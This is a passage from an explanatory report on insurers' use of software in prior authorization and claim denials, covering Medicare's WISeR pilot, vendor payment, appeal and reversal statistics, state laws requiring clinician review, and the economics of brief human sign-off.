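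Some requests never reach medical review because a vendor dismisses them as duplicates, as outside the program, or for lacking required information such as a valid Medicare number. A dismissal may feel much like a denial to a patient waiting for treatment, but the doctor can usually correct the form and resend it.

After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with a clinician who has expertise in the condition. CMS expects a decision within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. The guide sets no minimum time for the clinician's review and doesn't specify whether the clinician reads the record before or after seeing the software's conclusion. The order could matter a good deal, because doctors in the experiments described earlier often followed wrong suggestions.

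On paper, this is a stronger check than the one former employees described at Cigna, because the clinician has to review the request itself. That requirement does not guarantee a thorough review. Virtix Health, the vendor for Washington state, stresses in *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model* that an algorithm cannot deny care, and attributes most refusals to documents that do not yet fully meet Medicare's criteria. A refusal over inadequate paperwork can be correct under WISeR's rules but still be the wrong medical judgment if the patient qualifies for the treatment.

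Virtix also reports that its average turnaround fell from a peak of 8.97 days to 0.51 days by week 11. Turnaround is the time from request to answer, and most of it may be waiting in a queue, so it is not comparable to Cigna's 1.2 seconds, which measures the doctor's own time.

### How WISeR's vendors earn their money

A vendor earns nothing for approving a request. For each refusal that stands, CMS pays it a share of what Medicare would typically have spent:

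payment = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The regional benchmark is Medicare's average spending on the service and whatever doctors bill with it, excluding what the patient pays. The discount is the percentage of claims for the service that Medicare was already denying as medically unnecessary in that state in 2025, so vendors don't earn money for savings that predate them. The quality multiplier is 100, 95 or 90 percent, depending on the vendor's score. Terzo gives the vendor's share as up to 20 percent, but the guide of May 2026 sets it at 25 percent.

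For a service with a benchmark of $4,000 and a discount of 10 percent, the vendor earns $900 from a refusal that stands if its quality score is high, and $810 if the score is in the lowest band.

CMS argues that the scheme discourages unjustified refusals. Its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* explains that the vendor gets only one payment per patient for a given service and bears the cost of every resubmission. The vendor loses that payment if the doctor wins approval on resubmission or the claim succeeds on appeal. CMS also audits decisions for accuracy, and it can withhold payments or remove a vendor that performs badly.

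These are deterrents, but the ones attached to individual cases depend on someone contesting the refusal. If the doctor gives up, the vendor keeps its $900 whether or not the refusal was right, unless CMS intervenes. The quality multiplier, however, applies to every payment, so it is a stronger deterrent than a 10 percent reduction might suggest. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 refusals that stand, worth $900,000 at the full rate. Dropping to the lowest band would cost it $90,000, and it would need about 111 more refusals at $810 each to make up the loss. Whether that is enough to deter a vendor depends on how many wrongful refusals go uncontested and how many it takes to lower the score.

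The vendor's clinicians may not feel this incentive. CMS does not describe any link between an individual clinician's pay and refusals. However, the vendor chooses how many clinicians to hire, how many cases to give each one and what they see on the screen.

### What the disclosure suit brought out

On January 29, 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, asked CMS for its records on WISeR. It wanted the vendors' contracts, any audits and any tests of the software for accuracy or bias. CMS had released nothing by late March, and EFF sued under the Freedom of Information Act. EFF's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2026) cites concern among health experts, care providers and lawmakers that relying on AI for coverage decisions could seriously harm patients.

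CMS has since released records in batches. EFF published about 1,000 pages in September (Cohen, 2026, *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*), and a second batch of more than 800 pages followed in October (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*).

Accounts of the September records differ on the number of refusals. Terzo reports that two vendors refused 5,944 requests in three months. EFF says two vendors refused more than 20,000 in the program's first three months, and refers to a status report of March 30. One count may include resubmissions or dismissals that the other leaves out, but that is a guess, and the correct figure is unclear. EFF does not give the total number of requests, so neither count can be used to calculate a refusal rate. But EFF says Virtix refused more requests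 than it approved in that period.

Even a refusal rate would not measure how well the reviewers work. Virtix's rate could be high because its software flagged too many requests, because doctors in Washington sent incomplete records, or because many of the requests failed Medicare's criteria. CMS chose these services because it suspected overuse, so some refusals are to be expected.

The other widely reported figure, the 83-day wait, is an extreme case from a status report, which lists one request as still unanswered after that time. The same records show that vendors missed the three-day limit on a significant number of requests in the first months.

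Reviewers in Ohio may have had no denials to check, at least at first. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the vendor there, told CMS that its software was not fully tested and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. If Innovaccer did so, its early approval rate does not measure the software's accuracy or its clinicians' judgment. Doctors in Ohio still complained of long waits.

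The October records include letters from CMS to four of the six vendors, sent between January and March. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, a Newsweek article from November 2026, summarizes them:

| Vendor | CMS's complaint | Vendor's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon (New Jersey) | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes |
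| Zyter (Arizona) | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Said the problems were technical and did not affect clinical review |
| Virtix (Washington) | Blank or incomplete letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" | None in the release |
| Innovaccer (Ohio) | Online portal still not working after an extension | None in the release |

Only the letter to Virtix directly raises the question of whether refusals were justified, and it doesn't answer it. CMS sent the letter on March 17, around the program's 11th week. Virtix says its decisions had become much faster by then. The law firm Parker Poe (2026) notes that CMS's later findings against Virtix concerned its operations, not the accuracy of its AI. Hanson also points out that the letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care.

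CMS maintains that human review, audits and financial penalties protect patients. Members of Congress have asked for more evidence. In a June letter, Rep. DelBene's office (2026) complained that CMS had released no comprehensive data on the WISeR program and asked for answers by July 15. GAO decided that the notice launching the program was a rule that CMS should have submitted to Congress. The Senate voted in July not to take up a resolution to repeal the program. WISeR was still running in early December, under a temporary spending law that expires on December 11.

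The records released so far contain a lot about contracts, payment and delays, but less about the software. EFF says important questions remain about the AI that vendors use. The records do not show how often clinicians approved requests that the software had marked for refusal.

### What a low override rate can mean

Even if all three organizations published their override rates, a low rate would be ambiguous. Reviewers may agree with the software because it is usually right. They may also defer to it, fear trouble if they disagree, or lack the time to find its mistakes.

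The invented example below compares two insurers. At each, software proposes 1,000 denials and reviewers turn 40 of them into approvals.

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed denials that were wrong | 50 | 250 |
| Wrong denials that the reviewer overturned | 38 | 38 |
| Right denials that the reviewer overturned | 2 | 2 |
| Override rate | 4% | 4% |
| Wrong denials that went out | 12 | 212 |

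The reviewers at A caught about three-quarters of the software's mistakes, and those at B caught about 15 percent. A report listing only the override rate would make the two groups look identical. A high override rate can also mislead, because it may reflect poor software or reviewers who overturn sound denials.

Blind re-review of a random sample would distinguish A from B. The insurer, or preferably someone independent of it, would draw 400 of the 960 denials that each set of reviewers let stand and give the full records to new clinicians, who would apply the same coverage criteria without seeing the software's output or the original decision. The sample should include some approvals so that the clinicians don't assume every case is a denial. They would overturn about 5 of A's 400 denials and about 88 of B's. Having two clinicians judge each case separately would show how much of the disagreement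 comes from criteria that reasonable people read differently.

This method would help even with PxDx. If Cigna's records are right, its doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial, which is too short to read a file. But we can't tell from that speed how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. The list may have been mostly right, in which case the doctors' signatures added nothing but did little harm, or it may have been wrong thousands of times.

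Re-review would show that B's reviewers miss errors, but not why. For that, the insurer needs to look at how they work:

- **Deference:** Have some reviewers record their own decision before they see the software's. If they catch more of its mistakes than those who see it first, deference is part of the problem.
- **Too little time:** Record whether reviewers open the file and how long they spend on it, then reduce the caseload for some of them, chosen at random. If they catch more mistakes, the usual caseload is too heavy.
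- **Pressure:** Compare decisions before and after a change in targets or bonuses, and check whether managers reverse overrides or question the people who make them.

These causes overlap. A reviewer with 300 cases to finish may defer to the software because they have no time to do otherwise, and a target can produce the same behavior even if no one mentions the software. Insurers could also directly measure how many mistakes reviewers catch by planting test cases, such as old requests that experts agree the insurer should approve, labeled as proposed denials. This would work only if reviewers couldn't recognize the test cases.

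WISeR is the easiest of the three to examine this way. Its coverage criteria are public, its rules require a clinician's review before each refusal, and CMS already audits the vendors' decisions. If vendors recorded the software's conclusion before the clinician saw it, CMS could publish how often clinicians overrode the software alongside the audit results. It could also draw a separate sample of automatic approvals, which no clinician has to check.

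## Complaints, appeals and patient surveys

Insurers don't publish how often their reviewers overrule software, but many have to report how often they reverse a denial after someone appeals. These figures don't separate denials that software proposed from other denials, so they can't isolate the reviewer's part in the process. They also cover only the few people who appeal.

### How many people appeal, and how many succeed

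KFF, a nonpartisan health policy research organization, analyzes the data that insurers send to CMS. The Medicare Advantage figures below come from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). The figures for marketplace plans, which people buy for themselves on the federal website HealthCare.gov, come from KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026).

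| 2024 | Medicare Advantage | Marketplace plans |
|---|---|---|
| What the insurer decided | Prior authorization requests | In-network claims, after treatment |
| Decisions | 52.8 million | 451 million |
| Denials | 4.1 million (7.7%) | about 85 million (19%) |
| Share of denials that someone appealed | 11.5% | about 0.3% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 80.7%, in full or in part | 34% |

The last marketplace figure is slightly uncertain because KFF reports that insurers upheld 66 percent of appealed denials, but its counts (165,863 of 262,982) work out to 63 percent.

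The gap between 81 and 34 percent is weak evidence about which insurers make better decisions, because the two columns count different things. Prior authorization disputes are often about whether the patient needs the care. Only 5 percent of the reasons marketplace insurers gave for denials concerned medical necessity. A quarter were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information, and 13 percent were that the plan excludes the service, in which case an appeal has little chance. The marketplace data also don't count a claim as denied if the insurer paid it when the doctor resubmitted it, so the mistakes that are easiest to fix appear as neither denials nor reversals.

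KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) compares the prior authorization figures for 2025 that the largest insurers posted on their websites. These insurers reversed 67 percent of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage and 43 percent in marketplace plans.

The 67 percent isn't evidence that reversals fell from 81 percent the year before, because it covers only six Medicare Advantage insurers and leaves out urgent requests. KFF also had to weight the insurers by membership, because they don't have to publish the number of appeals. Kaiser Permanente, which reversed 40 percent of appealed denials, therefore counts in proportion to its membership, even though its members appealed only 1.6 percent of denials in 2024.

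### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Medicare Advantage insurers reversed about 380,000 denials on appeal in 2024, or 9 percent of all the denials they issued. If every appeal was decided correctly, the error rate was between 9 percent, if all the unappealed denials were right, and 98 percent, if all of them were wrong. The appeal data can't narrow that range.

First, people choose which denials to appeal. Doctors are more likely to appeal a case with a strong record, which pushes the reversal rate above the error rate. Many people with good cases also give up. Medical Economics' *Prior auth reform* (2026) describes a survey of physicians in which 59 percent said they don't appeal because they expect to lose, based on past experience, 52 percent said they lack the staff time, and 49 percent said the patient can't wait. Their pessimism fits the marketplace figures better than the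 Medicare Advantage ones. Yaver, an expert whom Connole quotes, says older people in cognitive decline may find it especially hard to appeal.

Second, the doctor may send new documents with the appeal. If the original request left out a required test result, the insurer could have been right both to refuse it and to approve it later.

Third, an insurer may concede an appeal even though it thinks its denial was correct. If a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's star rating, Medicare's public quality score. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) raises the possibility that plans reverse denials to avoid this. Marketplace plans face no automatic review, which may partly explain why they reverse fewer denials. Any insurer might also pay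 a small claim because fighting it would cost more.

An audit of randomly chosen denials avoids the first and third problems. The inspector general of the federal health department (HHS OIG) audited a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials and 250 payment denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed the case files, and physicians examined the medical records for some of them. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) reports that 13 percent of the prior authorization denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules, and 18 percent of the payment denials were for claims that met both Medicare's rules and the insurer's own billing rules. By contrast, insurers reversed about 75 percent of the denials that people appealed in 2014–2016.

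The 13 percent, too, includes some denials that weren't clearly mistakes. These rested on the insurer's own clinical criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan, and the guidance at the time didn't settle whether insurers could apply such criteria. In other cases, the insurer had asked for more documents although the file already contained enough, so new paperwork on appeal doesn't prove that the first request was incomplete.

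Still, a 13 percent error rate among denials is high when so few people appeal. The Texas Medical Association's *Medicare Advantage Plans Wrongly Denied Prior Auth, Payment Requests, Fed Report Shows* puts the number of wrongly denied requests at an estimated 1,631 in that one week, or nearly 85,000 over a year at the same pace. In 2018, according to HHS OIG, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 1.5 million prior authorization requests and reversed 86,193 of those denials on appeal, just under 6 percent. If the 2019 error rate also applied in 2018, appeals corrected fewer than half of the wrong denials.

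Most of the unjustified payment denials in the audit's sample came from people making mistakes during manual review, such as overlooking a document, or from errors in how the insurer had programmed or updated its system. Manual review therefore did not reliably prevent wrong denials, and it caused some of them. The audit can't show how many other errors the same reviewers caught.

### Denials of care after a hospital stay

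The inspector general examined the subject again in 2026, this time for care that patients need after leaving the hospital. The table shows the results as KFF reports them, and the last column is the product of the two before it.

| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of all denials reversed on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
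| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

Appeals of nursing facility denials succeeded more than twice as often as appeals of the other denials, but the share of all denials overturned differed only slightly. Patients may have appealed only the clearest nursing facility cases, or insurers may give in more readily when less money is at stake. A nursing facility stay costs Medicare about $16,000 on average, compared with $43,000 for a stay in a long-term care hospital. Reversal rates for inpatient rehabilitation denials ranged from 14 to 86 percent across insurers, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA).

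The nursing facility figures are for June 2024 and cover 19 companies with 29.3 million members, about 86 percent of Medicare Advantage enrollment (PALTmed, 2026). They include separate results for naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that developed nH Predict. According to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, naviHealth handled half of the requests and denied 14 percent of them, while insurers denied 11 percent of the requests they handled themselves. Insurers reversed 97 percent of the naviHealth denials that were appealed. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 percent of its own, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

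A rate that close to 100 percent could mean that nearly every appealed denial was wrong, or that UnitedHealth concedes these appeals as a matter of policy. Either way, people who don't appeal go without care that the insurer would have covered on appeal. But it isn't possible to tell from the rate whether software, a reviewer or a missing document led to the first denial. These denials were also about whether to admit patients, while nH Predict is best known for forecasting how long they will stay.

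### The 90 percent claim

The 90 percent error rate in the nH Predict lawsuit rests on an allegation in the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) that the insurer or a federal administrative law judge reverses over 90 percent of denials. The patients' lawyers make this allegation "upon information and belief", meaning they believe it but have not yet proved it. They take their 0.2 percent appeal rate from a KFF study of marketplace plans in 2021, so it doesn't describe Medicare Advantage. UnitedHealth Group denied both allegations in its *Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2025).

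Even if both figures were right, they would not imply a 90 percent error rate. Suppose an insurer issues 100,000 denials and 13 percent of them are wrong, as in the federal audit.

| | Wrong denials | Right denials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issued | 13,000 | 87,000 | 100,000 |
| Appealed | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Reversed on appeal | 180 | 0 | 180 |

Of 100,000 denials, 200 (0.2 percent) were appealed, and 180 of those (90 percent) were reversed. The appeals prove only that those 180 denials were wrong. The error rate is 13 percent, but it can't be calculated from the appeals, because an insurer that was wrong 5 percent or 95 percent of the time could have had the same 200.

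The low appeal rate the lawyers cite weakens their case on accuracy. At the actual Medicare Advantage appeal rate of 11.5 percent, a 90 percent reversal rate would mean that at least 10 percent of all denials were overturned. If people appealed naviHealth's nursing facility denials at the average rate of 18 percent, insurers reversed about one in six of those denials. That is far below 90 percent, but still a poor record for decisions about people who have just left the hospital.

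### What patients and doctors report

Surveys include people who never appealed. KFF's marketplace analysis cites a January 2026 KFF poll in which 33 percent of insured adults said an insurer had refused to cover care or medication prescribed by their doctor in the past two years. Two-thirds called delays and denials by insurers a "major problem". KFF reported that in a July 2025 poll, 24 percent said their insurer had delayed care in the past two years. Because the first figure covers refusals and the second covers delays, the lower figure doesn't mean that problems were rarer in 2025.

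Many patients don't know what they can do about a denial. In KFF's 2023 consumer survey, only 40 percent believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51 percent weren't sure. About one in ten respondents who had an insurance problem in the previous year filed a formal appeal.

None of these polls can measure the effect of automation, because patients who receive a denial letter usually cannot tell whether software proposed the denial. Doctors have the same difficulty. In December 2025 the American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,000 practicing physicians about prior authorization (PA), and 60 percent were concerned that AI would raise denial rates. The question asked how concerned they were that insurers' use of AI "increases/will increase PA denial rates" (AMA, 2026). This wording covers both present and future effects, so a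 physician who has never seen an AI denial can still report concern. The proportion was 61 percent in the AMA's survey a year earlier, so concern barely changed while insurers' use of AI was growing.

The physicians' other answers describe their experience, but they can be hard to reconcile with insurers' records. Thirty-two percent said insurers often or always deny their requests, and 74 percent said denials had risen over five years. Medicare Advantage insurers deny about 8 percent of requests. The survey covers every kind of insurance and includes prescription drugs, so the answers and the records could both be accurate, but people also tend to remember refusals better than approvals. The AMA, which campaigns against prior authorization, recruited physicians for its 2024 survey from an online panel and accepted only those who handle these requests in a typical week.

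Only 24 percent of the physicians said that qualified clinicians consistently review denials, although about 60 insurers had pledged in June 2025 that a licensed, qualified clinician would review every denial on medical grounds. Physicians can't watch that review, so many of them must be judging from the letter or from a phone call. They have better evidence about the insurers' doctors they speak to when they phone to contest a denial. Of the physicians who make such calls, 16 percent said that the insurer's doctor often or always has the right qualifications. The AMA counted a doctor as qualified only if he or she was licensed in the same state and practicing in the relevant specialty, so an insurer could keep its pledge without meeting the AMA's definition.

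### Complaints about wrong bills

Patients can complain to their state's insurance department, and people in Medicare Advantage can complain to CMS, which assigns staff to monitor complaints about each plan. Insurers in nearly every state report denials, appeals and prior authorization requests to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, but KFF notes that only state regulators get the full data. The public can see a short national summary, which gives an average denial rate of 16 percent for 2024.

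Even complete complaint files would be a poor guide to errors in automated coding, and a low number of complaints would not show that the software is accurate. A patient first has to notice that a code is wrong, which is unlikely when the error doesn't change what they owe. The bill seldom shows whether a coder or a program chose the code. If the patient complains, the hospital can correct the bill without finding out, or telling anyone, how the mistake arose. To trace it to the software, an investigator would need the hospital's log of what the program suggested and what the coder changed.

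A case from the 2022 federal audit shows how an error in an insurer's automated system can go unnoticed. According to the physical therapists' association (APTA, 2022), a Medicare Advantage insurer's system used the wrong taxpayer number for a physical therapist and so treated the therapist as outside the plan's network. The insurer refused the claim and discovered the programming error only when the inspector general asked for data on the case.

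A bill before Congress, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act, may lead to better figures on automated denials. According to KFF, it would require Medicare Advantage plans to report how many requests they approved or denied with the help of technology such as AI. Regulators could then compare denial rates for requests decided with and without such technology.

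## Why insurers keep a human reviewer

Some insurers already let software approve requests by itself. They could let it refuse them too, but most insurers say a clinical reviewer is involved before a request is refused. The law may require this, the reviewer may catch mistakes, and a signature may help in court. Customers and regulators may also want a person involved, and a very short review costs almost nothing. An insurer can have several of these reasons at once, but they lead to different behavior. Reviewers need time and the patient's record to catch errors, but an insurer that only needs a signature doesn't have to provide either.

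### The federal rule for Medicare Advantage

One reason is legal. Under a federal regulation reproduced by FindLaw, a Medicare Advantage plan that expects to refuse care, wholly or partly, as medically unnecessary must first have a physician or other appropriate health professional review the decision. The reviewer needs a current, unrestricted license. CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024), a memo to the plans, adds that the reviewer's expertise must suit the service.

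CMS lets plans use software to assist with these decisions, but each decision must be based on the patient's own history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. In one CMS example, which closely resembles the dispute over nH Predict, a plan may use software to predict how long a patient will need nursing care, but it can't end coverage on the prediction alone. Someone has to reassess the patient first and find that she no longer needs that level of care.

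The rule also covers refusals after treatment. CMS had heard that some plans called these "payment" reviews and did not treat them as coverage decisions, and it rejected that reading. But the rule requires the reviewer only when the plan disputes medical necessity. A plan that accepts that a hospital stay was necessary but changes the diagnosis on the claim from sepsis to a urinary infection has arguably not disputed medical necessity.

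Neither the regulation nor the memo sets a minimum time for the review, requires reviewers to form a view before they see the software's output, or requires a person to check approvals. CMS enforces the rule through audits, in which physicians examine refused requests, and it can fine a plan or restrict its enrollment and marketing. In late 2024 the agency proposed further safeguards for automated systems but left them out of the final rule in April 2025, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026).

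### State laws

California's SB 1120 is the best-known state law. According to the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), the state already assigned these decisions to licensed professionals. The new law made clear that software can't replace them. Other states followed. The table combines the Kansas summary of the earlier laws with *AI health insurance laws* (2026), a guide from RISE, which runs conferences for health plans.

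| Law | Date | Who must decide | Decisions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | In force January 2025 | Licensed physician or other licensed professional competent in the clinical issue | Denying, delaying or changing care for medical necessity, before, during or after treatment |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Signed May 2025 | Physician licensed in the state | Denials of claims and prior authorization |
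| Texas SB 815 | Passed 2025 | A person, not software | Denials for medical necessity |
| Maryland HB 820 | Passed 2025 | Not software, and any tool must use the patient's own history | Denials in reviews of medical necessity |
| Nebraska LB 77 | Passed 2025 | Not software alone | Denying, delaying or changing care for medical necessity |
| Washington SB 5395 | In force June 2026 | Licensed physician or health professional | Denials for medical necessity |
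| Iowa HF 2635 | In force July 2026 | Qualified reviewer or clinical peer | Denying, delaying or downgrading a prior authorization request |
| Colorado HB 1139 | From January 2027 | Qualified professional | Denials for medical necessity |
| Georgia SB 444 | From January 2027 | Licensed health care provider | Adverse coverage decisions |
| Utah SB 319 | From January 2027 | Reviewer using independent medical judgment | Adverse coverage decisions |

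Alabama's law, in force since October 2026, focuses more on disclosure. It requires insurers to disclose their use of AI, base decisions on the individual patient, and certify each year that they monitor accuracy.

None of these laws appears to set a minimum review time, and few address independence. Arizona's is the clearest, requiring the physician to carry out an "individual review" and use "independent medical judgment", according to Fox News' *Arizona bans automated insurance claim denials*. It covers both claims and prior authorization, and it passed almost unanimously (*Can AI Replace Doctors Arizona Says No for Now*, 2026). An Oklahoma proposal would have required human review, but not necessarily independent review, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*.

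The more common wording forbids insurers to rely on software as the sole basis for a denial, a principle that the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) says these laws share. A doctor who glances at the software's conclusion and clicks to accept it could arguably satisfy that wording. Texas law goes further and bars software from making a denial "wholly or partly", as quoted by the American Medical Association, though insurers may still use it for administrative support and fraud detection. Regulators or courts will have to decide whether software "partly" makes a denial when it recommends one and a doctor signs it.

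Insurance regulators do most of the enforcement. In California, two departments share it, and a willful violation by a health plan is a crime. The Texas insurance commissioner can inspect an insurer's tools at any time. In Maryland, insurers have had to report their denials every quarter since June 2026, and the commissioner can investigate a sharp rise. According to the National Law Review, Washington's commissioner can audit the software, and insurers there must tell the patient the credentials and specialty of the clinician who oversaw a denial. This lets the patient check the clinician's qualifications, but it doesn't show whether the clinician read the file.

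### Decisions the laws leave alone

Almost all the state laws concern medical necessity, as KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) points out. Software can still approve a request without human review, and in most states it can also deny a claim because the plan excludes the service or a form is incomplete. This gap is large because marketplace insurers rarely cite medical necessity when they deny a claim.

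Most of the laws also do not cover coding edits, including downcoding, in which an insurer replaces the code on a claim with a lower-paying one. Indiana and Illinois are exceptions. Since July 2026, Indiana has barred insurers from downcoding based on AI alone without a health professional's review. From 2028, Illinois will require a person to review every downcoding decision against the CPT guidelines.

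Many people with employer coverage get no protection from these state laws. When an employer pays the claims itself and hires an insurer to administer them, a federal law called ERISA generally overrides state insurance rules. According to KFF, only these self-funded plans are exempt, and they cover most but not all workers with employer coverage. Stateline's *States try to rein in health insurers’ claim denials, with mixed results* puts the number of people outside state protection at 156 million, but that figure counts everyone with employer coverage.

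ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of each claim. The Labor Department has not explained what that means for AI, but it did bring a case against a large claims administrator that allegedly denied claims in bulk without judging each one. The settlement created a fund for the patients.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

The Trump administration has tried several times to limit state regulation of AI, but by the end of November 2026 none of its main attempts was a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists them. An executive order in December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments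 on a policy statement under which federal rules would displace conflicting state laws, such as Colorado's general AI Act. That act is separate from Colorado's new health insurance law.

EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to do this. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* agrees about executive orders but says the threat of federal lawsuits does put pressure on states.

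Congress could override state laws, and the leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. In June, the two circulated a draft that would have suspended some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The later bill would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. It would keep state rules for organizations that use AI, so the requirement that a clinician decide denials would probably survive. Rules that let a state audit the software itself seem more likely to be overridden, especially when the insurer also developed the software. In November, Trahan proposed letting states keep any law stricter than the federal one.

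### What a denial is worth to the insurer

Even where the law requires a reviewer, the insurer largely decides how careful the review will be. A formula shows what is at stake financially. Suppose a denial saves the insurer *D* if it stands. A share *p* of denials go to appeal, and a share *q* of those appeals succeed. Each review costs *r* and each appeal costs the insurer *k*:

expected saving = *D*(1 − *pq*) − *r* − *pk*

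The table uses the appeal rates reported earlier. The values for *D* are the $135 that Cigna expected to save on each denied nerve test and Medicare's average cost of $16,000 for a nursing facility stay. The other two values, $150 an hour for a reviewer and $200 to handle an appeal, are assumptions.

| Denial | *p* | *q* | Saving after a 1.2-second review | After 5 minutes | After 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
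| $135 test, marketplace appeal rates | 0.3% | 34% | $134 | $122 | $59 |
| $135 test, Medicare Advantage appeal rates | 11.5% | 80.7% | $99 | $87 | $24 |
| $16,000 nursing facility stay | 18% | 95% | $13,230 | $13,220 | $13,150 |

Review time matters a lot for cheap tests but hardly at all for nursing care, where hurrying reviews saves the insurer very little on the reviewer's pay. The last row probably overstates what the insurer saves by refusing a nursing facility, because the patient may then need home care that the insurer also covers.

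Appeals have a much larger effect. If every patient who was refused a nursing facility appealed and 95 percent still won, the saving after a five-minute review would fall from about $13,220 to $590. In practice, the success rate would probably drop as weaker cases came in. Denials of the $135 test would start to lose money once patients appealed about half of them, assuming the marketplace success rate. Patients can now draft appeal letters with AI tools from Sheer Health and Counterforce Health, according to PYMNTS. If these tools raised the appeal rate for the test from 0.3 to 10 percent, the saving would fall from $122 to about $98.

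In the formula, penalties are another cost, equal to the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size. If a regulator penalized one nursing facility denial in 100, the fine would have to exceed $1.3 million to wipe out the average saving. Stateline reports that large insurers can easily absorb state fines. The law professor Amy Monahan (2026) observes in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials*, a review of an article by Jennifer Oliva, that ERISA's "notoriously limited remedies" weaken the deterrent further in employer plans.

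But the formula treats right and wrong denials alike. To see what a good reviewer costs the insurer, suppose software proposes 1,000 denials of the $135 test and 130 are wrong, the rate the federal audit found for Medicare Advantage requests. If doctors sign them all after a glance, the insurer saves about $134,000. If they spend five minutes on each and overturn all 130 mistakes, it saves about $104,000. More than half of the $30,000 difference is money the insurer owed for valid claims, and the rest is the cost of the doctors' time.

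Careful review would therefore pay for itself only if wrong denials cost the insurer an average of about $230 each in fines, damages or lost business. If only one wrong denial in 100 led to any such cost, that one would have to cost about $23,000.

Having a doctor sign off on denials costs an insurer very little. At $150 an hour, the roughly 100 hours that Cigna's doctors spent on more than 300,000 denials would have cost about $15,000. An insurer that thought its reviewers added nothing would still have good reason to pay that much to stay within the law.

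These sums apply to an insurer that pays claims from its own funds. In a self-funded employer plan, the employer keeps *D*, and the administrator's incentive depends on its contract.

### Catching errors, defending decisions and reassuring people

The evidence that reviewers catch many errors is thin, because override rates are missing and the 2022 federal audit traced mistakes to manual review. The law also explains where insurers place reviewers better than a desire to limit losses does. Wrong approvals cost insurers money, yet approvals are the decisions they are most free to automate. But insurers may automate approvals simply because they approve most requests and checking them all would slow everyone down.

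A human reviewer can also help an insurer defend its decisions legally. When a Medicare Advantage patient uses the fast appeal process to contest the end of nursing care, the plan has to prove that its decision was correct and give a specific explanation. A clinician's notes are the obvious evidence. RISE advises plans to document the human review of each tool's output now, because regulators will ask for that record later. It also suggests checking whether they could show how a reviewer "shaped" each denial. A plan can't show that with a signature alone, and a log that records one second of review per case would hurt its defense.

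Insurers keep human reviewers partly to reassure the public. No new law forced the insurers that pledged clinician review in 2025 to do so, though states were passing such laws at the time. In a December Fox News poll described by KFF Health News, 63 percent of voters were very or extremely concerned about AI. Large customers can also make demands. In September 2026, Connecticut announced AI rules for the insurers that run its state employee health plans (Golvala, 2026, *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*).

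The law best explains why insurers keep reviewers for medical denials, and the low cost of a brief review why the reviews can be so quick. Some insurers may also want to catch errors, but that would be easier to believe if they published how often reviewers overrule the software.

### The dispute over nominal review

Insurers and federal officials defend prior authorization as a control on waste. MACPAC, which advises Congress on Medicaid, found some studies suggesting that it can cut costs without harming the quality of care, according to the Kansas summary. Prior authorization can steer patients to cheaper treatments and keep plans from paying for unproven ones. MACPAC also found that it can delay or block necessary care. Officials similarly defend Medicare's WISeR pilot as a control on fraud and cost, but doctors and patients have called it "horrendous" (Tahir, 2026, *Medicare’s AI Push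 Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*).

On this view, software should approve the easy requests quickly and leave clinicians responsible for the refusals. A survey of 93 insurers by state regulators gives this some support. Among companies selling individual major medical insurance, 68 percent were using or exploring AI to approve prior authorization requests, and only 12 percent to deny them. But the insurers reported their own practices, and a company whose software flags requests for a doctor to refuse may not count those as AI denials. A simple code-matching system like PxDx may not count as AI either.

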